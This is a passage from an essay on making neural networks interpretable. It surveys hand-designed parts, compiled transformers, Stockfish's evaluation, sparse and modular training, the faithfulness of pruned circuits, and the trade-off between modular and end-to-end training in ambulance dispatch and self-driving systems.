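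In the expert systems of the 1980s, specialists recorded their knowledge as rules. Mitchell describes how these programs failed in situations the rules didn't cover, because the specialists relied on knowledge they weren't aware of and never wrote down. The post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because of the domains they learn, not because they are made of matrices. If so, writing the same knowledge in a tidier notation would not remove most of the difficulty.

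Even if someone labelled every part of a network, people might still not understand it. Nathan Helm-Burger imagined a network of a billion nodes, with an accurate description a few paragraphs long for each node. He thought the complexity would still overwhelm people. Reading one description a minute, day and night, would take a person about 1,900 years. On a scale where 1,000 units would make large models safe to rely on for critical decisions, he guessed from intuition that converting a model into this form would be worth 1 to 5.

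One participant proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Another replied by citing three large programs that people wrote and use: Unity, a game engine with a physics simulation; RenderMan, Pixar's model of how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Perhaps no one person fully understands any of them, but people can understand, test and improve them in pieces.

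The three programs are good counterexamples to the rule as stated, but they don't show that people could write a model that reads any text or recognises whatever is in front of a camera. Physicists had already worked out the laws of optics when programmers wrote RenderMan, but nobody has comparable laws for what makes a sentence sarcastic. The programs also don't refute Byrnes's own version of the rule, which is that interpretable models are too simple to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence.

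Probabilistic programs occupy a middle position. Such a program describes how data might arise through random choices, and inference runs it backwards to find the choices that best explain what someone has observed:

P(choices | data) ∝ P(data | choices) × P(choices)

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that models handwritten characters as pen strokes. The program chooses a number of strokes, builds each one from smaller movements, and sets where each begins relative to the earlier ones. To recognise a new character, it searches for strokes that could have produced the image. After one example, it picked the matching character from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

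The designers decided in advance that some variables would describe strokes, so readers know where to look for them. But the program learned its collection of small pen movements from data, and those movements have no names. One commenter who works on probabilistic programming called this the difference between structural and naming interpretability, and thought that language models could help with the names. A sceptic doubted that a model would have either kind if it were a billion times more complicated and had to cover everything from the colour of tyres to tricks for proving inequalities. Names that a language model adds afterwards are hypotheses, like the names given to features in a sparse dictionary.

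### Writing the weights of a network

People can also design parts inside a neural network. Researchers at OpenAI did so with curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, first studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained end to end. In simplified form, the network works as follows:

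1. Early neurons respond to short edges at different angles.
2. A curve detector receives positive weights from edges that lie along its curve and point in the right direction at each place.
3. It receives negative weights from edges that point in conflicting directions.
4. Detectors for other orientations use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated.

The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description, and obtained working curve detectors. This is a demanding test of the description, because the new detectors would have failed if it had left out something essential. People also know why each weight in the new network has its value, which nobody knew about the original until they studied it. But the researchers got the design from a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have designed the classifier without training one.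 Curves are also among the simplest things an image classifier has to detect.

A compiler can do this kind of work automatically. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then built Tracr, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x it proceeds like this:

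| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, each variable has a name and its own coordinates in the residual stream, where its exact value can be read. An attention layer computes the average. The network uses these variables, so changing one has exactly the effect it should. For example, if someone changes the third entry of "Is it x?" to 1, the fractions become 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which is what the network would output for x, a, x, x.

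Researchers can check interpretability tools on compiled networks because they already know how those networks work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. It recovered the connections that mattered in two Tracr programs. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because a compiled network has mostly zero weights and keeps its variables separate, whereas a trained one usually has few zeros and may store many features in overlapping directions.

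Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions by gradient descent, to make them more like trained ones. In addition to a loss on the final outputs, they used a loss on the difference between each layer's activations and those of the original program, to encourage the smaller network to keep the same steps. Even a network compiled from a program people wrote can need a local objective like this to preserve the program's meaning during training.

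### How a designed part drifts from its fact

A hand-written rule can stop matching its fact because the world departs from the rule's assumptions. Suppose the lane detector assumes a flat road and a level camera at height H. If a point on a lane line appears x pixels to the side of the image's centre and y pixels below the horizon, its sideways distance from the camera is

distance = H × x / y

The programmer measured the camera's height as 1.5 metres. Heavy luggage then lowers the car, which brings the camera down to 1.4 metres. The program still multiplies by 1.5, so it overestimates every distance by about 7%. It reports 1.29 and 2.57 metres when the true distances are 1.2 and 2.4. The code hasn't changed, so it is still clear to a reader.

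When people design a variable but fit its value to data, the value can include the effects of things the rest of the model leaves out. A simple epidemic model has a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ, and early in an outbreak infections grow at the rate β − γ. If people recover in about a week, γ is 1 per week. Suppose infections are steady, so the true β is also 1, but the number of tests doubles every week and reported cases double with it. Someone who fits the model to reported cases will get β = 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69, because the fitted β includes the growth in testing, and will conclude that each patient infects about 1.7 others instead of one.

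Drift can also happen when people adjust other parts to compensate for an error. Suppose the lane detector always reports the right-hand distance 0.2 metres too short. Engineers tune the steering module on recorded driving and arrive at

ŝ = k(d_R − d_L + 0.2)

The extra 0.2 cancels the error, and the car drives well. If someone later repairs the detector, the steering module computes 0.2k instead of zero when the car is exactly in the middle of the lane, and steers as if the car were ten centimetres too far left. The detector is now exact, but the rest of the system doesn't use its output as the true distance. Engineers who looked only at the driving would conclude that the repair had made things worse, and might well undo it.

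### Stockfish's evaluation

The chess engine Stockfish is an example of people tuning designed parts around each other. Until 2020, its hand-written evaluation formula added up terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and so on. Most terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two according to how many pieces remained. Users could print a table showing how much each group of terms contributed to the score.

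People chose the terms, but they judged changes to them by results. Volunteers lent their computers to play thousands of games between the old version and a proposed new one, and the developers generally kept a change if the new version won more games. This is a little like end-to-end training on top of human engineering, and it affected what the numbers meant. For example, the number named "knight value" was, by itself, a poor guide to what a knight is worth. In the last versions before 2020, the formula valued a knight at about six pawns in the middlegame and four in the endgame, compared with the three given in chess books. This was probably because the basic value of a pawn was low, since pawns earned separate bonuses for where they stood and what they could do.

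In September 2020, Stockfish 12 added a neural network called NNUE, based on a design that Yu Nasu had created for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its first version took as input 41,024 yes-or-no facts, most of which combine the square of a player's own king with the type and square of another piece. People designed these inputs, so each has an exact definition, but the hundreds of numbers that the network computes from them do not. The developers trained early networks partly to predict scores that Stockfish had reached by searching ahead with its hand-written evaluation formula.

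The developers announced that Stockfish 12 would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. For a few years the program kept the old formula for some lopsided positions, but the developers removed it in version 16.1, in February 2024. Programmers used to set the value of each piece by hand. Stockfish can now estimate the value of a piece on the board by removing it, running the network again and reporting how much the score changed.

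In chess, a learned evaluation beat a designed one by a wide margin, even though skilled people had worked on the designed one for years and had an excellent way to test it. The change made the evaluation harder to read, though by less than it seems, given what had happened to the knight. A user could see from the old table that a score came mostly from an exposed king, and removing pieces one at a time doesn't reveal that. Stockfish kept its hand-written search, so people still know how the program compares moves, but not why its network scores one position higher than another.

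### Programs written by language models

Language models have changed this choice because they can write programs that would take people far too long to write. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in words and records of some games. The model wrote a Python program that tracks the state of the game and lists the legal moves. The researchers ran the program on the recorded games, had the model correct the errors, and then used a standard search algorithm to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this system played at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly.

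MuZero's dynamics network does the same job as this program, but nothing requires its hidden state to describe the board. The Python program has variables for the cards and the pieces, and a person can compare them with the real game after every move. But the recorded games test only the rules that came up in them. If no player in the records ran out of cards, the code for that case could be wrong and still pass.

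McDermott's warning also applies with more force here. Language models write plausible names fluently, so a variable called "discard_pile" is weak evidence that anyone or anything has made sure it contains the discarded cards. A reader can still use his remedy, which is to rename the variable "G0034" and see whether the tests are enough to establish what it contains. But the first premise of the labels argument needs a qualification, because although the Python program would run identically with random names, the language model reads the names whenever it revises the code, and a misleading one could cause a new error.

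*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to games with more complicated and less predictable motion, including the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. A language model writes many small programs, each covering one regularity, such as what happens when the ball hits a paddle. The system multiplies their predictions together:

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

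Gradient-based fitting sets the weights θ from observed play. Suppose one program gives the ball a 90% chance of going up and a 10% chance of going down, while another gives 40% and 60%. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined chance of going up is 0.9 × √0.4 / (0.9 × √0.4 + 0.1 × √0.6) ≈ 0.88.

Each program is short enough to read, but its weight depends on the other programs in the model. If two programs describe the same bounce, fitting can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing any prediction, so a low weight doesn't show that a program is wrong or unimportant.

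## End-to-end training with added pressure towards readable parts

Engineers who train a whole network for one output can still make some arrangements of its parts cheaper than others. They add a term to the loss,

L = L_task + λR

where R is large for networks that are hard to read, or they restrict the weights or activations to similar effect. Unlike a concept loss, R usually doesn't say which part should stand for which fact. The penalty on squared activations that favoured the lane distances over their mixture was a term of this kind, although it did so by luck. The methods below try to do it on purpose.

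### Neurons that compete

An early attempt changed the activation function and left the loss alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to discourage language models from spreading features over many neurons, as happens in superposition. They replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

which makes the neurons in a layer compete. A feature held by one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out almost unchanged at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to 0.25 in each.

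Used alone, the function made neurons easier to read, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, restored the lost performance. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

To measure readability, the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two on the passages that activated it most strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the added pressure towards readability raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33%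 to 42%.

LayerNorm can undo the competition. Suppose a feature produces the values (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU turns them into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which looks like weak activity in two neurons. These new values have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so LayerNorm turns them back into (1, −1, 1, −1). The next layer receives the spread-out feature at full strength, but a researcher looking at the activations before LayerNorm, as the raters did, would hardly notice it.

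Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features survive this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. He didn't sort them blind and looked at only one neuron, but performance also recovered along with the ability to spread features, which supports the suspicion. The researchers still considered the change an improvement, because they understood more features than before. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, especially in a network designed to make strong activations readable.

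### Clusters of weights

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, put the pressure on groups of neurons. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix W into k clusters and measure how much of the total squared weight stays inside a cluster:

C = (sum of W_ij² with i and j in the same cluster) / (sum of all W_ij²)

If a small layer has weights of 3 and 2 inside its clusters and two weights of 1 between them, the share of squared weight inside clusters is C = (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.87. With two clusters, random weights would give 0.5, and an ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6, even when an algorithm searched for good clusters.

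The researchers arbitrarily assign neurons to equal-sized clusters before training, without deciding what each cluster is for. Training then reduces L_task − λC, which penalizes strong connections between clusters.

C can rise without the clusters becoming more independent. If the small layer gained a weight of 10 inside a cluster, leading to a neuron whose output nothing uses, C would rise to 113/115 ≈ 0.98, but the connections between the clusters would be as strong as before. Switching clusters off is a better test of independence. Golechha and colleagues did this with a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, running it with only one of its four clusters and then with all but one. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly handled ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have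 a pointed front.

The network needs the weights in the deer cluster for one of its answers, but this doesn't show that the cluster represents a particular fact. It might detect antlers, brown fur and woodland, and the experiment doesn't separate these. "Deer" is also one of the ten labels the network was trained to produce, so finding the weights behind that answer reveals little about how the network reaches it. Nobody has tested the guess about the pointed front.

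The researchers also pruned the networks to find the smallest circuit for each class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the network trained with the extra term. Some of this gap follows directly from the method, because the extra term had already pushed the connections between clusters towards zero, and with four equal clusters these connections make up three-quarters of each matrix.

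So far, this pressure seems to do little harm to performance. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no connections between clusters. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with this pressure, most of its correct predictions needed only one or two of four clusters, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned model often needed three or four. The researchers report no loss of performance on the tasks they tried, but they used small models and left harder tasks to future work.

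### Routing updates to chosen parts

In a clustered network, chance largely determines which cluster handles trucks. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets engineers choose. They give each training example a mask that determines which regions of the network it can update. For an activation a and a mask value m, the network computes

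a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where "stop" blocks the slopes, as in layer-wise training. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the output. But the slope of a′ with respect to a is m, so if m = 0, the example sends no correction back through that activation.

Engineers could let night-time images update only the first half of the lane detector's neurons and daytime images only the second half. Switching off the first half should then harm driving at night more than driving during the day. Golechha and colleagues say one benefit of the method is that a user can remove an ability by removing the region that learned it.

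The mask controls which data a region learns from, but not what it learns. Neurons trained on night images might respond to headlights reflected in a wet road, or they might find lanes equally well in daylight. Every neuron also remains active on every image, so the steering module can come to rely on the "night" neurons during the day. And if the daytime neurons also work at night, removing the night region won't remove the model's ability to find lanes at night. Engineers therefore have to test whether switching off a region has the effect its name suggests. They also have to sort the training data, although they don't need to measure any lanes.

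### Transformers with few connections

The most thorough attempt to build readable language models this way restricts individual weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They lowered the fraction they kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't collect a concept from hundreds of places, so this training discourages the model from spreading concepts out.

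To see whether this helped, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The procedure is:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Freeze each node that is off at its average value over the training text.
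3. Leave the weights alone and train the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node that is on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well. Removing each circuit while keeping everything else made the model do badly at the task.

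#### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first of its two steps, an early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, which indicates that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Later, an attention head copies the second number to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to better matches. In this case, the first number is the key and the second is the value. If the query is 1, and the key is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 19 other tokens, the opening mark gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 19) ≈ 0.89. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for every other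 token, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

The description treats the query as a constant. Fixing it at one value raised the model's loss on ordinary code less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero, so this is a fair simplification. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. That is few enough that someone might have found this circuit without knowing what to look for. The other two circuits the researchers studied in detail are more entangled. One, which tracks whether brackets are nested, uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network.

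#### The cost of sparsity

Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. However, Gao and colleagues have not yet kept circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. Modern AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, which an Nvidia H100 does about 16 times as fast as any other arithmetic. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into these blocks. The researchers therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

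They suggest using sparse models to explain dense ones instead. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, so it is too early to tell how much of a dense model a sparse one can explain.

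Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

### One weight at a time

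A circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters, whatever the task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate rules for identifying those places, each as a short Python function.

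A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the others. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.00004 of that increase, so it recovers 90%. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text. One weight passed easily with the rule "the token is *import* or *from*".

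| Model | Tested on the same text | Tested on new text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(Percentages of the nonzero weights sampled.)

The dense models' scores fall almost to zero under the strictest test, so most of their rules had fitted coincidences in the text. The sparse models keep a good part of their scores. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but didn't change the order of the four models.

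The comparison somewhat favours sparse models, because few weights in a dense model have a large effect on their own, and a rule for a tiny effect is hard to verify. A dense model could still have readable parts that each consist of many weights. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some of these may follow rules that the method can't express, such as "this phrase refers to a person".

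The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. They can still make a neuron's label more precise. For example, one neuron in the sparse code model seems simply to detect numbers, but several of its nine incoming weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

Ordinary training may produce more readable parts than this comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions of a sparse autoencoder. If so, researchers can trace circuits through neurons in models that nobody trained to be readable. But even a circuit with few neurons can contain neurons with several meanings.

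### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Researchers can't optimise readability itself, so all these methods optimise something measurable, such as strong activations with one meaning, weights that stay inside clusters, or small circuits. A general objection is that a network or a pruning method can do well on the measure without the network becoming any easier to understand.

Drori tested this for circuit size with a nonsense task that the model hadn't learned to do. Given a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," the model must continue with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" was easier, taking about 10 nodes. But a method that reveals only what a model does shouldn't have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

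A commenter on Drori's post explained how a pruned circuit can favour a word that the full model doesn't. Suppose four nodes add 3, 2, −3 and −2 to the score of the word "is". The total is zero, so the full model doesn't favour the word. Removing the two negative nodes raises the score to 5. The pruned circuit is small and gives the "right" answer, but only because pruning removed the nodes that cancelled the positive scores.

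Drori found signs of the same problem on sensible tasks. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have used a different method.

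As Drori says, these results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size relies on the same kind of pruning, so it may not hold under a stricter method. Drori also froze inactive nodes at zero, while Gao and colleagues used the average. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

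#### Tests that are harder to satisfy by accident

The commenter proposed an adversarial test. Researchers choose the nodes to keep, and an optimiser then selects which of the others to switch off in order to make the circuit fail. In the four-node example, it would leave the two negative nodes on, and the score would fall back to zero. Without limits, the optimiser could exploit random noise to break a genuine circuit, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for every example in a batch.

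Causal scrubbing is a stricter test still. Replacing any supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value from unrelated text must make no difference, and values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass. Drori thinks the standard may be too strict.

Another good test of a circuit is to use it to predict something surprising about the full model. According to the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested lists, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in a flat list of 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction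 is better evidence for the circuit than its size is, because nobody had optimised the circuit to predict the failure.

The test of individual weights is also a useful check on sparse transformers because it played no part in training or pruning them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that engineers could train models to increase the share of weights that pass. That might work, but the share would no longer be an independent check, and researchers would need another.

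### Training on the intervention itself

Another response to the objection is to train on a measure that is as close as possible to the property people want. If they want the rest of a model to use a part as a representation of a certain fact, they can intervene on that part during training and penalise the model when the intervention has the wrong effect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) does this with a method called interchange intervention training.

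People first supply a causal model, meaning a small set of variables and rules, and assign each variable to a part of the network. For the driving system, the causal model could be ŝ = (r − l)/2, with l assigned to the detector's first output and r to its second. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the base, but set one part to the value it has for the source.
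3. Make the same swap in the causal model.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the difference between the two results.

Two detectors with the same ordinary loss can differ on this loss. If the base has l = 1.2 and r = 2.4, and the source has l = 1.8 and r = 1.8, swapping only l in the causal model gives (2.4 − 1.8)/2 = 0.3. A detector that passes on l and r also gives 0.3. With a detector that passes on a = 2l + r and b = l + r, the swap combines a = 5.4 from the source with b = 3.6 from the base, so the steering module computes (3b − 2a)/2 = (10.8 − 10.8)/2 = 0. The steering module that follows the car in front would also fail.

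The loss doesn't ensure that a part outputs the right value. A detector could output 10l instead of l, and if the steering module divided by 10, every swap would still give the correct angle. The detector could also leak information that the steering module ignores. So the method directly trains how the value is used, but making the detector's output exact would require a concept loss on that output.

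*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to predicting glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. It points out that if this loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be a valid simplified description of the network. The guarantee covers every possible pair of inputs, but training can try only some of them. The result can also depend on which part of the network is assigned to which variable.

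This method requires more from people than the others in this section, because they must know the rule that connects the variables and be able to work out the right answer after each swap. In the driving example, that means knowing the lane distances in both images. If the rule is incomplete, the two losses conflict. For instance, if human drivers turn the wheel more gently in narrow lanes, a network trained to follow (r − l)/2 under every swap would predict their steering less accurately.

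## Systems of separately trained parts and the pull towards joint training

Many systems contain models that different teams trained for different jobs. An ambulance service, for example, might have one model that predicts journey times, another that predicts the number of emergency calls, and a program that uses both to decide where to station ambulances. The service can leave the models as they are, or connect them and train them together to reduce patients' waiting times.

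In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that joint training almost always does better on whatever metric people track. Engineers start with parts that have clear jobs, measure how well the whole system performs, and adjust every part to improve that number. The parts gradually stop doing those jobs, until nobody can interpret them separately. They called this way of training supervising outcomes. The alternative, supervising process, means judging each part or reasoning step by whether it does its own job well. They pointed out that computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems before end-to-end training replaced them.

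The argument has a sound core. If separate training gives two parts the parameters φ₀ and θ₀, joint training can start from there, so the best result it could reach is at least as good:

min L(φ, θ) ≤ L(φ₀, θ₀)

This covers only the metric L on the training data. Gradient descent may not find the best result, and the system may do worse on new data or on anything L doesn't measure. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes simple experiments in which training everything at once was inefficient and sometimes failed completely.

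### Correct predictions that lead to a worse decision

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues) proves that joint training can improve a system even when every part already does its job perfectly. The proof concerns models that predict the average of each quantity without error, followed by a program that makes the best decision for those averages.

Suppose ambulances can wait at site A or site B. Half of all days are busy, with three calls, and the rest are quiet, with one. A journey from A takes 30 minutes on busy days and 10 on quiet days, while a journey from B always takes 22 minutes. The models correctly predict an average of two calls a day and an average journey of 20 minutes from A. The program multiplies the average number of calls by the average journey time, gets 40 minutes of waiting a day for A and 44 for B, and chooses A. But the true average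 for A is (3 × 30 + 1 × 10)/2 = 50 minutes, because the slow journeys happen on the days with the most calls.

Joint training could correct the decision by making the journey-time prediction wrong. If the journey model output 25 minutes for A, the program would get 25 × 2 = 50 and choose B. Any output above 22 would have the same effect. Ambulances would arrive sooner on average, but the label "average journey time" would no longer describe the model's output.

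Cameron and colleagues show that separate training is optimal when costs depend linearly on the predictions, but that there is no limit to how much worse it can be than joint training when costs depend on products of related quantities. They list several published applications that multiply separately predicted quantities, but couldn't get the data to measure how much separate training hurt any of them.

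The ambulance service could also train a model to predict the total waiting time from each site. That would give the right decision and keep every name accurate. The problem arose because the interface carried only averages, and people can sometimes fix an interface without joint training. But they have to notice the problem first, whereas joint training would correct the decision even if nobody knew that journeys and calls were related.

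### Why some parts stay separate

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that systems supervised by process could keep themselves that way, with an evaluator checking that each part still had a clear role. One commenter doubted that anyone would maintain such a check under pressure to improve performance. He thought reuse was a better reason for parts to stay separate. A company that makes robotic arms could train one network to turn camera images into motor commands, or connect a general vision network to a general control network through a shared description of objects. The general networks would probably be cheaper, because many products would share the cost of training them.

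Reuse also gives people a reason to keep the meaning of an interface fixed. If the company retrained the vision network for its own arm, the new outputs might not work with anyone else's control network. A fixed format can still be hard to read, as 2l + r and l + r were, but a part is easier to sell if the buyer can understand its outputs.

Separate parts are also easier to improve and repair. The developer of one text-to-speech program built it from four models, partly because a single model would have needed far too much computing power. He could later upgrade one of them and trace many problems to a single part.

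Another commenter pointed out that a system trained only for outcomes may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which its owners would want to avoid for their own sake. One sceptic doubted that separate parts help with this. He said that people can predict a system's behaviour better by knowing what it was optimised for, and in what environment, than by reading thousands of lines of code. He would rather use people's limited time to specify the outcome. That seems reasonable for ordinary behaviour in familiar conditions, but less helpful when a car stops in the middle of the road and an engineer has to find out why.

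### Self-driving cars

The traditional self-driving system has a perception module that turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module that estimates where the objects will go, and a planning module that chooses a path. Engineers can compare each module's output with what was on the road. But the planner can't use anything the list leaves out, and mistakes in the earlier modules carry over into its plan.

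UniAD, a research system from 2023, keeps these tasks but trains the modules to support the final plan. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its modules pass each other queries, which are learned lists of numbers. So UniAD resembles a jointly trained concept bottleneck with much wider variables. Its modules have named outputs, such as detected objects, but the queries can carry much more information than these outputs. The detected objects could all be correct while the planner relied on other information in the queries.

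Joint training slightly affected the named outputs. *DualAD* (2024), which builds on UniAD, reports slightly worse perception after end-to-end training, both in its own model and in UniAD, and attributes this to the focus on prediction and planning. In return, planning tends to improve. *UniTeD* (2026) found that learning perception and planning together worked better than learning them separately, and suggests that less information was lost between modules and fewer errors built up.

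Another system omits much of this structure. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that the system's planned paths led to a collision within three seconds 0.43% of the time, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and that it ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD. The collision rates come from open-loop tests, which compare planned paths with recorded drives. The car never follows the planned paths, so the rates are weak evidence about real driving.

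More structure can also improve a jointly trained system. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained UniAD to score possible plans by several criteria and tested it where the car's actions affected what happened next. With UniAD's original planning module, which compresses the whole scene into one query, the driving score was 40.5. Giving each criterion its own query raised it to 59.4. The higher score doesn't show that each query contains only what its criterion needs.

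#### What the companies keep

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The main components exchange learned lists of numbers, and corrections pass through all the components during training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo uses these to check planned paths, run simulations and evaluate the driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry's early collections of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, but also rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands. A separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. The named outputs can therefore affect the driving through this check. Neither account uses an intervention to test whether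 the planner itself uses them. In such a test, an engineer could delete a pedestrian from the list of objects and see whether the proposed path changes.

Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that Waymo benefits commercially if regulators adopt that standard. Thirumalai may well be right, but Waymo gave no figures that would let outsiders compare the designs.

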